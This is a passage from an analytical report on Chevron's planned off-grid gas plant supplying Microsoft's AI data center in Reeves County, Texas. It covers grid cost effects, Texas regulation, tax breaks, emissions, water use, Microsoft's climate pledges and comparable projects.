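However, until Kilby connects to the grid, it will also pay nothing toward the existing network, which costs about the same whether or not Microsoft uses it. A grid-connected data center that paid its full $140 million a year would leave less for others to pay, unless it needed new lines that cost even more. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) lists a requirement that data centers help reduce residential bills among the steps regulators are taking.

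### Competition for turbines, workers and gas

The new plant will use turbines that other plants could have used, though it will not take electricity from existing customers. Argus reports that waits for gas turbines have reached seven to eight years and that Engine No. 1 reserved about 4 GW of them before it partnered with Chevron. GE Vernova planned to reach a production rate of about 20 GW a year in 2026. Seven of its 384 MW turbines equal about 13% of a year's output at that rate. A utility that has to wait longer for a turbine may keep an older, less efficient plant running, and its customers will pay for the extra fuel.

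Most of this effect would exist even if Microsoft used the grid, because someone would still have to build plants to meet its demand. Being off the grid makes the effect somewhat larger because Kilby can't share reserves with other plants and needs its own, perhaps two large turbines' worth.

Kilby will also need electricians, welders and engineers in a county with about 4,000 households. Oil companies, pipeline builders and utilities in West Texas hire many of the same workers. If wages rise, new power lines will cost more, and ERCOT's customers share that cost. The effect is probably small and will fade when construction ends.

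When the pipelines out of West Texas have room, Kilby's demand for gas could also slightly raise fuel costs for other Texas power plants, and electricity customers would pay some of that increase.

### The Texas rules on large customers

The main Texas law on the subject is Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 20 June 2025, according to Compute Law Blog. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* directs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, to set connection standards for sites that demand more than 75 MW. Microsoft's campus is almost 27 times that size, but the standards apply only to customers that request a new or larger grid connection, so they will not affect the campus while it stays off the grid. The American Public Power Association notes that off-grid sites generally fall outside ERCOT's connection process, although they may still have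 to register with the commission.

A separate section of the law covers data centers that take power from existing plants, defined as those operating and registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generators on 1 September 2025. ERCOT has 120 days to study such an arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or impose conditions. In July 2026 the commission allowed an AI data center next to a wind farm on the condition that it cut its demand quickly in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). The law treats these cases more strictly because the grid can lose supply it already relies on. Kilby does not pose that problem, which supports the developers' first premise.

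On 3 August 2026, Governor Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process before any of them moves forward (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). ERCOT had requests for more than 474 GW, over five times its record demand, and about 90% of the new requests were for data centers. Each project must disclose its tax incentives, water use, owners and any plans to generate its own power.

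The audit covers projects seeking a grid connection, although the announcement's subtitle refers to "any data center project". The penalty for failing the audit is the loss of that connection. TechSpot reports that projects with their own power are exempt, and Blum reported that Kilby is exempt. Energy Forge One has requests in ERCOT's queue, but they are for generators, not for a data center. If Microsoft has not requested grid power for the campus, it may also avoid the audit's disclosure requirements, including the one on tax incentives.

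ERCOT suspended the notices it had planned to send to its first group of applicants on 7 August, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Later that month, it was aiming to finish the Texas governor's data center audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). In mid-September, it was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

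Regulators continued to write connection rules during the freeze. The table shows how the main steps affect Kilby.

| Date | Step | Effect on Kilby |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | Abbott signs Senate Bill 6 | Connection standards apply only if the campus requests grid power |
| 18 June 2026 | The commission approves a new ERCOT process for studying large requests | Would apply to a later request |
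| July 2026 | The commission approves rules on staying connected through voltage and frequency disturbances | Would matter once the campus connects |
| 3 August 2026 | Abbott orders the audit and freeze | Does not stop an isolated plant |
| 18 September 2026 | The commission adopts connection standards | Would set the terms of a later connection |
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for revising how customers share transmission costs | Could change what a connected campus pays |

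### What changes when Kilby connects

Chevron's planned grid connection in 2030–31 could help other customers. If the campus uses 2,000 MW and every turbine is running, Kilby will have about 670 MW to sell. Selling that power would add to ERCOT's supply and tend to lower the wholesale price. Boland told Argus that the project would eventually provide excess power to the grid.

The connection could also add to demand on the grid. If a large turbine failed while the campus was using the plant's full output, Microsoft could draw more than 300 MW from ERCOT. The cost to others would be highest on a hot afternoon, when power is scarce. Microsoft could also expand the campus and power the new servers from the grid, which would make it more like any other large customer.

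Senate Bill 6 gives other customers some protection. A large customer must help pay the utility's cost of connecting it and show a financial commitment to any new transmission lines. When ERCOT orders emergency power cuts, utilities must also be able to cut off large customers that connected after 2025. ERCOT's new process includes an option for customers that agree to use less grid power when local lines are overloaded. This could suit Kilby well because the campus could keep running on its own turbines.

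The standards that the commission adopted in September are softer than the ones it proposed in March. DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee and extended the deadlines for customers to start using power. According to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026), the fee would have been $50,000 per megawatt, or $100 million for a 2,000 MW request, whereas a customer now pays a flat $100,000 to start a connection study. The customer can also fall up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT, while other projects may be waiting for that capacity.

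The largest risk to other customers is probably the way Texas divides transmission costs. Under the four-peak method, a campus that ran on Kilby's power during the four busiest intervals would pay very little for the network. ERCOT might still need lines that could deliver hundreds of megawatts to the campus during an outage, in which case other customers would in effect pay for Microsoft's backup. Senate Bill 6 requires the commission to review this method and amend its rules by the end of 2026, so the commission could fix the problem years before Kilby connects.

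### The $10 billion tax estimate and the 2,000 jobs

Chevron expects Kilby to generate more than $10 billion in state and local tax revenue and to support almost 2,000 jobs. It did not say how it calculated either figure, what period the tax revenue covers, or how many of the jobs would be in construction and how many would be permanent.

The power plant alone is unlikely to produce $10 billion in property tax. Spread over 20 years, that would be $500 million a year, or about 7% of the plant's reported $7 billion cost. Texas property taxes are usually around 2% of taxable value. At that rate, the tax would total about $2.8 billion over 20 years, even if the plant's value never fell and it received no tax break.

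The estimate therefore probably includes the data center. A 2 GW AI campus can cost tens of billions of dollars, most of it for servers that the owner replaces every few years. If the plant and the campus had an average taxable value of $25 billion, a 2% annual tax would raise $10 billion over 20 years. Chevron may also have counted sales taxes or gas production taxes, or used a longer period. If the estimate includes the campus, much of the revenue will depend on how many servers Microsoft installs and how local authorities value them.

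Even so, the sum would be large for Reeves County. Permian Basin Oil and Gas Magazine's *Reeves, Pecos-Barstow-Toyah ISD lead counties, school districts in revenue* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2025 the county received $109.4 million in property taxes from oil and gas, and the local school district received $309.3 million. An extra $500 million a year would exceed the two combined. But some of it would go to the state, and Texas also makes school districts with high property wealth pass on part of their local revenue.

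The jobs figure is harder to test because the jobs a project "supports" often include those at suppliers and local businesses. Most of the direct jobs will probably be in construction. A gas plant of this size might need around 100 permanent staff, and the data center could employ several hundred more. If 2,000 people worked at the site at once, there would be one worker for every two households in the county, so many would have to come from elsewhere.

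### The school tax abatement

Energy Forge One has applied for a tax break under the Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology, and Innovation (JETI) Act of 2023. The act limits the property value on which a large project pays certain school taxes, in return for commitments on jobs and investment. According to WIRED's *A Chevron Texas Power Plant Seeks School District Tax Break* (2026), the board of the Pecos-Barstow-Toyah school district approved the application in February.

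The abatement is worth more than $227 million over 10 years, according to *In Reeves County, The Poorest Kids Pay For Microsoft's AI*, a critical article in the partisan Texas newsletter Lone Star Left. A rough calculation supports the figure. If the act exempted half of a $7 billion plant from a 0.65% school operating tax, it would save about $23 million a year. Lone Star Left writes that the state has also approved the abatement, but WIRED described Chevron as still applying in May.

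According to the newsletter article, the state covers the abatement, so the district should not lose the money, although the title suggests that local children will bear the cost. Taxpayers across Texas would cover it, at about 75 cents per resident a year. This weakens the developers' second premise, because the public would pay a small part of the plant's costs through taxes.

Chevron probably does not need the abatement. Companies seeking such incentives must typically show that their project would not be viable without them, according to National Law Review's *The “But For” Dilemma* (2026). In the earlier example of a plant that earns 15% a year, losing the abatement would reduce the return by only about 0.3 percentage points. Three months before the school board voted, Chevron told investors that it had chosen West Texas, although it may have applied for the abatement before then. A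 small saving can decide between two similar sites, but Chevron considered this one the most competitive in the world.

The abatement's value for money depends on how many permanent jobs it creates. If all 2,000 jobs were permanent and none would exist without the abatement, the state would pay about $114,000 for each. With 100 permanent jobs at the plant, it would pay about $2.3 million for each.

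Microsoft could get a larger tax break, though it is unclear whether the campus will qualify. Texas exempts equipment in qualifying data centers from the state's 6.25% sales tax, which would save Microsoft $625 million on every $10 billion of servers. Counties can also reduce property taxes for new projects, but Chevron has not announced any such agreement with Reeves County. It also has not said whether the $10 billion estimate accounts for the school tax abatement.

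### Local and voter opinion

There is little public evidence of what Reeves County residents think of Kilby. The school board's vote shows some official support. Oil and gas property makes up 83% of the district's tax base, so its leaders have a reason to welcome a plant whose value does not follow the oil price. Lone Star Left, a newsletter, objects to the abatement and the plant's emissions, but this doesn't show how many residents agree.

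Voters elsewhere have been hostile to data centers. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states on 3 November 2026, and Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Kilby's isolation from the grid is a good answer to the concern about utility bills, at least at first, but it does not address water use or air pollution. Putting a gas plant next to the campus also concentrates more of the pollution in one place.

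Texas politicians are under similar pressure. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called Abbott's freeze "all hat and no cattle" and asked for laws instead, TechSpot reports. Abbott has promised to work with the legislature next session to phase out "outdated tax incentives" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). The Public Utility Commission and ERCOT have also recommended a law that would make data centers register and report their electricity and water use. Unlike the freeze, such a law could apply to campuses that never connect to the grid.

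## Carbon emissions, air pollution, water and Microsoft's climate pledges

At full output, Kilby would emit about 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Microsoft reported about 17 million tonnes for its whole business, including suppliers, in the fiscal year ending June 2023. Microsoft has promised that by 2030 it will remove more carbon from the air than it emits, but the power contract would run until about 2048.

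### Carbon dioxide from the turbines

Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The table uses that figure to estimate emissions at the three heat rates used earlier for fuel (in million Btu per megawatt-hour), for the contracted 2,670 MW and for a steady 2,000 MW, the stated size of the campus.

| Plant type | Heat rate | Kilograms per megawatt-hour | Million tonnes a year at 2,670 MW | At 2,000 MW |
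|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combined-cycle | 6.4 | 339 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Kilby's mix | 7.9 | 419 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| All simple-cycle | 9.0 | 477 | 11.2 | 8.4 |

Some of these emissions result from Kilby not being connected to the grid. An all-combined-cycle plant would emit about 1.9 million tonnes less a year for the same electricity, but that design is riskier without a grid connection.

Energy Forge One's air permit application proposed carbon dioxide emissions of about 10.5 million tonnes a year. This is slightly above the 9.8 million in the table, probably because it covers every machine on the site, including the spares. However, according to Lanin's *What Microsoft and Chevron Left Out of the Pecos Headlines*, the October 2025 application listed a plant of about 2,595 MW, while Global Energy Monitor now lists 2,868 MW. If the emissions figure is for the smaller plant, the average heat rate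 is about 8.7, and supplying the full 2,670 MW would release about 10.8 million tonnes a year.

*A Pollution Footprint the Size of Texas* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, estimates that 130 proposed gas power projects in Texas could emit 115 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, raising the state's emissions by 13% over 2021 levels. Kilby's 10.5 million tonnes a year would add about 1.2% to the 2021 level, as much as the annual emissions of 2.4 million cars. The group published its estimate months before Energy Forge One applied for a permit, so the 115 million tonnes may well not include Kilby.

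Kilby would emit less than half as much carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour as a coal plant, but more than the ERCOT average of roughly 350 kilograms, which wind, solar and nuclear plants bring down. Comparing Kilby with that average somewhat overstates its extra emissions, because if Microsoft drew 2,000 MW from the grid instead, much of the added power would come from gas plants at first. The gap between Kilby and the grid would grow over time, because developers keep adding solar farms and batteries to the grid while Kilby's emissions per megawatt-hour would barely change.

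### Methane leaks before the gas reaches the plant

Natural gas is mostly methane, and some of it escapes from wells, pipelines and processing plants. American regulators count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on its warming effect over 100 years. Over 20 years the factor is about 83, because methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down in about a decade.

At full output, Kilby would burn about 3.5 million tonnes of gas a year. If a share *L* of all the gas produced escapes, the leak is 3.5 million × *L* / (1 − *L*) tonnes. The table treats the gas as pure methane and adds the leak to the 9.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the turbines.

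| Share that escapes | Methane, tonnes a year | Total over 100 years, million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35,000 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
| 2% | 72,000 | 11.8 | 15.7 |
| 3.7% | 135,000 | 13.6 | 21.0 |
| 9.4% | 364,000 | 20.0 | 40.0 |

The two highest rates come from measurements in the Permian. Satellite data from 2018 and 2019 implied that about 3.7% of the basin's gas was escaping. Stanford University researchers who surveyed the New Mexico side by air between 2018 and 2020 found about 9.4%. Producers say they have cut leaks since then, so 9.4% is probably much too high for the gas Kilby will burn. At 3.7%, methane would add nearly 40% to the plant's climate effect over 100 years and more than double it over 20.

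Both measurements divide all the escaping methane by gas production, although the same wells also produce oil. Splitting the leaks between the two fuels by energy content would assign a little over 40% to the gas, reducing the 3.7% figure to about 1.6%. The Environmental Integrity Project's estimate is much lower, adding only 5 million tonnes for gas production, processing and transport to about 110 million from the power plants. For Kilby, the same proportion would imply that less than 0.5% of the gas escapes, even if all the added emissions were methane.

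The air permit does not cover these leaks. Energy Forge One proposed emitting 317 short tons of methane a year, a figure that includes only equipment at the plant.

Chevron could argue that the oil wells would produce this gas, and leak some of it, with or without Kilby. The argument is strongest when pipelines are full and producers burn off gas they cannot sell, since flaring releases about as much carbon dioxide as burning the gas in a turbine. It is much weaker when pipelines have room, as they probably will when Kilby starts, because another customer could then use the gas in place of other fuel. Any extra oil that producers can pump because Kilby takes their gas would also cause emissions.

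### Nitrogen oxides and other air pollutants

Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of a flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. They irritate the lungs and contribute to ozone and fine particles. The figures below come from Energy Forge One's application summary, which the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) published.

| Pollutant | Proposed emissions, short tons a year | Control named in the summary |
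|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 886 | Selective catalytic reduction |
| Carbon monoxide | 692 | Oxidation catalyst |
| Ammonia | 684 | None |
| Fine particles | 605 | None |
| Volatile organic compounds | 269 | Oxidation catalyst |
| Sulfuric acid mist | 195 | None |
| Sulfur dioxide | 177 | None |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 139 | None |

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes nitrogen oxides after the exhaust leaves the turbine. The plant sprays ammonia into the hot gas, and the mixture flows through a catalyst, usually a ceramic honeycomb with a coating of metal compounds. On its surface, ammonia and nitrogen oxides turn into nitrogen and water:

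4 NO + 4 NH3 + O2 → 4 N2 + 6 H2O

Kilby's proposed emissions work out to about 2.4 parts of nitrogen oxides per million parts of exhaust, which is normal for a plant with SCR. Large gas turbines often emit 15 to 25 parts per million before treatment, so without SCR Kilby might release 5,000 to 9,000 short tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

The catalyst works best at roughly 600°F to 800°F. Engineers can place it inside a combined-cycle block's boiler, where the exhaust has cooled to that range. Exhaust from a large simple-cycle turbine is usually above 1,000°F, so the plant has to mix in cooler air or use a catalyst that tolerates more heat. SCR also removes little until the catalyst warms up, but Kilby should need fewer cold starts than a plant that runs only when demand is high.

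SCR does not remove carbon dioxide, methane or particles. Some of the ammonia passes through without reacting, which is why Kilby would emit nearly as much ammonia as nitrogen oxides. In the air, that ammonia can combine with acids to form more fine particles. The separate oxidation catalyst turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and breaks down many organic compounds.

Energy Forge One gave the same figure, 605 tons, for particles of all sizes, so it is treating all of them as smaller than 2.5 micrometers, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The 139 tons of hazardous pollutants are well above the 25-ton federal threshold for a major source. Few people live near the site, which limits direct exposure, but ozone and fine particles can travel long distances, and the surrounding oil field already pollutes the air.

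### The air permit

The University of Houston article *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede* argues that TCEQ has become a principal state regulator of where AI data centers go, "without ever asking for the job". For an off-grid plant, the air permit is often the main state review.

Energy Forge One applied for three permits on 17 October 2025, and TCEQ agreed to expedite the review, according to the agency's *Notice of Receipt of Application and Intent to Obtain Air Permit*. They are a state air permit, a federal permit for large new sources of pollution in areas with acceptable air quality, and a matching federal permit for greenhouse gases. In early June 2026, TCEQ reached a favorable preliminary decision on all three, finding that the plant would not break air quality rules, according to Ecoportal's *Texas avanza con los permisos para la nueva central eléctrica* (2026).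 It then held a public meeting in Pecos on 10 June, where residents could comment on the draft permit.

TCEQ holds such a meeting when an interested person or local legislator asks for one, or when its director sees significant public interest. The meeting therefore suggests that someone had questions about Kilby, but it doesn't show that anyone formally objected. Ecoportal describes organized resistance to data centers in Amarillo and San Marcos but names no opponents in Reeves County.

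Opponents can ask for a contested case hearing, which resembles a trial, up to 30 days after TCEQ mails its response to public comments. They must show that the plant's emissions would affect them in a way not common to the general public, which few people could do because the plant is so far from a town. The hearing cannot consider noise, traffic or property values. It also cannot cover the permit for greenhouse gases, which are Kilby's largest emission by weight.

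The permit was still unfinished in July, and its timing became harder to predict when Governor Abbott told TCEQ to pause permit approvals for data center projects. This order was separate from his freeze on grid connections. Kilby was exempt from the freeze because it had no grid connection, but the pause may still have applied to it. TCEQ did not stop permitting completely, however. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two advocacy groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order.

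According to Foxhall's *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (2026), TCEQ had resumed its reviews by 17 November. By then, Abbott had lost his bid for re-election. ERCOT had finished its audit and TCEQ had approved a major permit for SpaceX, according to Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026). The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January 2027.

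It is unclear whether the pause delayed Kilby or whether TCEQ has since granted its permit. If the permit is still pending in January, a new moratorium could delay it. Chevron therefore has a strong reason to want the permit before the end of the year, when it also expects to make its investment decision.

### Water for the plant and for the data center

Chevron plans to supply the power plant with brackish groundwater, which is too salty to drink but usually much less salty than seawater. Using it would spare the region's fresh water, although heavy pumping can lower the water level in nearby freshwater wells if the aquifers connect. Operators typically remove the salt by forcing the water through membranes, and then have to dispose of the leftover brine.

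Chevron also said in June that it was "working to advance solutions" for reusing produced water, the water that comes out of oil wells along with the oil. Permian wells produce roughly 20 million barrels of it a day, far more than Kilby could use. But this water is often several times saltier than the sea and can contain oil residues, ammonia and radioactive material, so cleaning it is expensive and leaves a lot of waste. The plan is for the plant to use brackish groundwater, with produced water only a possibility.

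Chevron gave no water volumes in its announcement, but the plant's design allows a rough estimate. Simple-cycle turbines need little water. The combined-cycle blocks have to condense their steam, and their water use depends on the cooling method. Combined-cycle plants with cooling towers, which evaporate water, typically use about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so Kilby's two blocks would need about 5.3 million gallons a day at full output. With air cooling, which works like a car radiator, they might need less than 100,000 gallons a day, but air cooling costs more and reduces output on hot afternoons.

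Chevron's promise to avoid fresh water covers only the power plant, not the data center. Microsoft's data centers have recently used an average of about 0.3 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a 2,000 MW campus would use about 3.8 million gallons a day. In 2024, Microsoft introduced a design that circulates cooling water in a closed loop and evaporates none of it. If the Pecos campus uses that design, it will need very little water after the first filling, but its cooling equipment will probably use more electricity.

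### What Microsoft has promised

Microsoft set its main climate goals in 2020 and added hourly matching in 2021.

| Pledge | Deadline | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable supply | 2025 | Buy renewable power equal to 100% of the electricity the company uses |
| Carbon negative | 2030 | Remove more carbon than the company and its supply chain emit, after cutting emissions by more than half |
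| "100/100/0" | 2030 | Match 100% of electricity use, 100% of the time, with purchases of zero-carbon energy |
| Historical emissions | 2050 | Remove all the carbon the company has emitted directly or through electricity use since 1975 |

Blum wrote in August 2026 that Microsoft had "relaxed but not abandoned" its climate goals to move faster on AI. He did not say which goals had changed. Chevron's Jeff Gustavson told him that the issue was "still very important" to Microsoft, but Gustavson was speaking for a supplier.

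#### Annual and hourly matching

Under annual matching, a company buys as much clean electricity as it uses in a year, regardless of when the clean plants generate it. A 2,000 MW campus would use about 17.5 million megawatt-hours a year. Microsoft could match that with about 7 GW of solar farms elsewhere in Texas, even if the campus burned gas every hour.

Hourly matching is much harder. Suppose the campus uses 2,000 megawatt-hours at noon and 2,000 at midnight, and Microsoft's solar farms generate 4,000 at noon and nothing at midnight. Over the two hours, Microsoft has matched 100% of its use in total but only 50% hour by hour, because the noon surplus does not count toward midnight. To match its midnight use, it would need power from batteries or from wind, nuclear or geothermal plants.

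Buying clean power elsewhere can still reduce emissions if it leads developers to build solar farms that would not otherwise exist. But those farms reduce emissions at other power plants, not at Kilby.

#### How Microsoft would count Kilby's emissions

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private accounting standard. It puts emissions from equipment a company controls in Scope 1, emissions from the electricity it buys in Scope 2, and emissions from its supply chain and products in Scope 3. Kilby's emissions would be Scope 1 for whichever owner controls the plant and Scope 2 for Microsoft. Both companies would report the same tonnes, which is normal under the standard.

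Companies report Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based figure usually uses the local grid's average emissions, while the market-based figure accounts for clean energy the company has bought. For fiscal 2023, Microsoft reported about 8 million tonnes by the location-based method and about 0.4 million by the market-based one.

Under the standard, a company that gets power directly from one plant generally uses that plant's own emissions rate rather than an average. A campus drawing a steady 2,000 MW from Kilby would add about 7.3 million tonnes to Microsoft's location-based figure, almost as much as the whole company reported for 2023. Microsoft could probably still buy enough renewable energy certificates to keep its market-based figure low.

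That option may not last. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has proposed rules that would require companies to match their electricity use each hour with clean power that could reach them. Until the Pecos campus connects to the ERCOT grid, no solar farm on that grid could deliver power to it. If the protocol adopts the rules without an exception for existing contracts, much of Kilby's carbon would appear in both of Microsoft's emissions figures.

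Microsoft could also pay for carbon removal, for example by funding forests or machines that extract carbon dioxide from the air. At an illustrative price of $100 a tonne, offsetting 7.3 million tonnes would cost $730 million a year, about two-thirds of the $1.12 billion capacity payment in the earlier illustration. Many machine-based methods cost several times that price per tonne.

### Whether the contract locks in 20 years of emissions

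Environmental critics argue that long gas contracts commit buyers to fossil fuel for decades. Lee (2026) notes in *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* that the Kilby agreement raises questions about environmental effects. In reply, the companies stress speed and reliability. Gustavson told Blum that carbon capture, renewables and eventually geothermal power could make gas plants cleaner.

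The table separates what the companies have agreed or planned from what they have only discussed.

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| 2.67 GW of gas power for 20 years | Contracted |
| First power in 2028 | Chevron's expectation; the contractual deadline is not public |
| Reliable supply | The contract includes performance standards, but the details are not public |
| Batteries to steady the plant | Planned; they do little to reduce emissions |
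| Solar power and more batteries | Possible; Chevron had not negotiated an expansion by July |
| Carbon capture | Possible; no published design, budget or date |
| Geothermal power | A longer-term possibility |

The take-or-pay terms do not necessarily oblige Microsoft to burn gas, since the company could in principle pay for the plant and leave it idle while using cleaner power. But the critics are largely right about the financial incentives, because idling the plant would save Microsoft little more than the cost of fuel, about $27 per megawatt-hour for a simple-cycle turbine with gas at $3 per million Btu. New solar power would have to cost roughly that little to pay for itself, and it would replace gas only when the sun was shining.

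Adding solar would still cut emissions. In West Texas, 1 GW of panels might generate about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year. If that replaced power from simple-cycle turbines, it would avoid about 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 12% of Kilby's emissions at full output. The panels would need around 6,000 acres, roughly three times the area of the current site, but empty land is plentiful in Reeves County.

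Carbon capture could cut emissions further. The usual method passes exhaust through a liquid that absorbs carbon dioxide, then heats the liquid to release the gas for underground storage. Gas turbine exhaust contains only about 4% carbon dioxide, so the equipment has to be large and uses a substantial share of the plant's energy. It would be easier to install on the combined-cycle blocks, because their exhaust is cooler. Capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide from those two blocks would remove about 2.9 million tonnes a year, just over a quarter of the plant's proposed emissions. The 44 simple-cycle turbines would still release more than 7 million tonnes a year at full output.

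The federal government offers a tax credit of up to $85 for each tonne of carbon dioxide stored, for 12 years. At the full rate, storing 2.9 million tonnes a year would be worth almost $250 million annually. To qualify, the owners would have to start building the capture equipment before 2033, less than two years after Kilby is due to reach full output.

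## Whether the arrangement can be repeated elsewhere

On Chevron's earnings call of 31 July 2026, Jeff Gustavson said that Kilby "provides a repeatable model". He also said that few data center power projects had long-term customers for behind-the-meter power, and that only Kilby had one "at multi gigawatt scale". Kilby may have been the only one in July, but by September an Amazon project in the next county probably had one too. Chevron could probably build a second plant in West Texas, but more slowly, because it would have to wait in line for turbines.

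### Comparable projects

The table lists the projects closest to Kilby in size or design. Planned capacities are the developers' own figures, and most are far larger than anything they have started to build.

| Project | Planned capacity | Customer | Stage | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilby, Reeves County | 2.67 GW | Microsoft, for 20 years | Contract signed, no investment decision announced | December 2026 |
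| GW Ranch, Pecos County (Pacifico Energy) | 5 GW | Amazon | In development | September 2026 |
| Project Matador, Carson County (Fermi) | 11 GW, including a 2.6 GW gas complex | Amazon, reportedly; terms unclear | Framework agreement for the gas complex | December 2026 |
| Data City, Texas, near Laredo (Energy Abundance) | 5 GW | None | Proposed | August 2026 |
| ExxonMobil, no site named | 1.5 GW | None named | Proposed in 2024; the company now concentrates on carbon capture | August 2026 |
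| Stargate, Abilene | 1.2 GW | OpenAI, through Oracle | Partly running, behind schedule | August 2026 |
| VoltaGrid's gas generators for Oracle | 2.3 GW | Oracle | Agreement announced | October 2025 |

GW Ranch is the strongest challenge to Chevron's claim. Blum wrote on 8 August that GW Ranch, Matador and Data City all lacked customers. Six weeks later, *Developer behind Amazon's Pecos County data center approaches Brewster County officials* (Cantrell, 2026) described Pacifico's gas plant and data center in Pecos County as owned by Amazon. An owner is at least as committed as a buyer with a 20-year contract. If Amazon is taking more than 2 GW there, Kilby is no longer the only project of its kind. Amazon may also have agreed to this before July without announcing it, in which case Chevron could have been wrong without knowing it.

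VoltaGrid, which supplies gas generators to data centers, is a less direct challenge. Its 2.3 GW for Oracle seems to cover more than one site, which may be why Chevron did not count it. Stargate has a customer and working data centers, but it is smaller than Kilby and also uses the grid. Blum considers ExxonMobil the only oil company that could match Chevron's scale, but ExxonMobil has chosen not to lead such projects. In its June announcement, Chevron had claimed only that Kilby was "among the largest" developments of its type in the country, which is still true.

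Matador went ahead without a dependable customer. In September 2025, an unnamed company with a good credit rating signed a non-binding letter of intent to lease part of the campus. In November it agreed to advance up to $150 million for construction. According to Converge Digest's *Fermi faces market turbulence as first Project Matador tenant steps back*, the exclusivity period expired on 9 December and the funding agreement ended two days later, before Fermi had drawn any money. Microsoft and Chevron also began with an exclusivity agreement, but theirs led to a contract.

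Fermi tried again with TensorWave, a small AI cloud company, announcing a "binding" lease in August 2026 and saying it intended to expand the partnership to more than 650 MW (Fermi, 2026). The lease reportedly ended in November. Amazon has reportedly made a commitment to Matador since then. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), a roundup of new agreements published on 2 December, covers both Fermi and Amazon's cloud business. Matador would be comparable to Kilby only if such a commitment were large and long enough to pay for a multi-gigawatt plant.

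### Why turbines are scarce

Kilby needed turbines, gas, land with water, permission to build and a buyer that lenders would trust. Turbines are the hardest of these to get for another project.

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. They have been cautious about adding factories because demand has collapsed before. American developers built roughly 200 GW of gas plants in the early 2000s and then almost stopped ordering. After a later slump, GE wrote off about $22 billion on its power business in 2018. A new production line also needs heat-resistant blades, which only a few specialized foundries can cast.

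At the end of 2025, GE Vernova reported about 83 GW of gas turbine orders and reserved production slots, just over four years of work at its planned rate of 20 GW a year. The total has probably grown since. Argus describes waits of up to seven or eight years. A developer that ordered at the end of 2026 might receive its turbines between about 2031 and 2034. Chevron and its partners expected theirs to start arriving in late 2026.

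The companies could move quickly because Engine No. 1 took a risk that few buyers would take. It secured about 4 GW of turbines, along with transformers and breakers, before it had an oil industry partner or a customer for the power. Joulent's Brian Boland told Argus that this allowed the project to meet Microsoft's 2028 timetable. If AI companies had lost interest in gas, Engine No. 1 would have had to resell its production slots or lose whatever it had paid for them.

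That early purchase will not supply many more plants. Engine No. 1's 4 GW of turbines are probably the seven GE Vernova 7HA.02 machines the partners announced in 2025, since seven would produce about 4 GW if each ran in a 573 MW combined-cycle block. If Kilby uses all seven, as Chevron's July chart suggests, none are left for a second project. If it uses the five in the permit documents, the remaining two could provide about 0.8 GW in simple cycle or 1.1 GW in combined cycle, less than half of Kilby's capacity.

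Chevron has some advantages in the queue for turbines. Gustavson said in July that the company was already discussing production slots with GE Vernova and other manufacturers, and he told Blum that turbine makers had become more eager to talk since the Microsoft contract. This is plausible, because a manufacturer with more orders than it can fill has good reason to prefer a buyer that already has a customer and is unlikely to cancel. But utilities and other technology companies can offer the same assurance.

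Chevron could also buy another developer's place in the queue. If this raised the total cost of the plant by 20%, the capacity cost in the earlier illustration would rise from $48 to about $58 per megawatt-hour. Smaller turbines and engines usually arrive sooner, but a plant of this size would need many more of them.

### Gas, land and water in other regions

Gustavson told Blum that Chevron was considering the Rockies, the Eagle Ford shale in South Texas, Ohio, Illinois and Indiana, but that West Texas was still its first choice. Chevron's own gas supply varies greatly among these places.

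Chevron could probably fuel three plants of Kilby's size in West Texas, but fewer in Colorado or North Dakota. On the July call, Mike Wirth said the company produces the equivalent of about 400,000 barrels of oil a day in Colorado's DJ Basin and 200,000 in North Dakota's Bakken. If a quarter of that is gas, as assumed earlier for the Permian, Chevron produces about 0.6 billion cubic feet of gas a day in Colorado and 0.3 billion in North Dakota. Kilby would burn about 0.5 billion a day, so Colorado could supply one such plant and North Dakota only part of one. These estimates include gas that Chevron has already promised to other customers.

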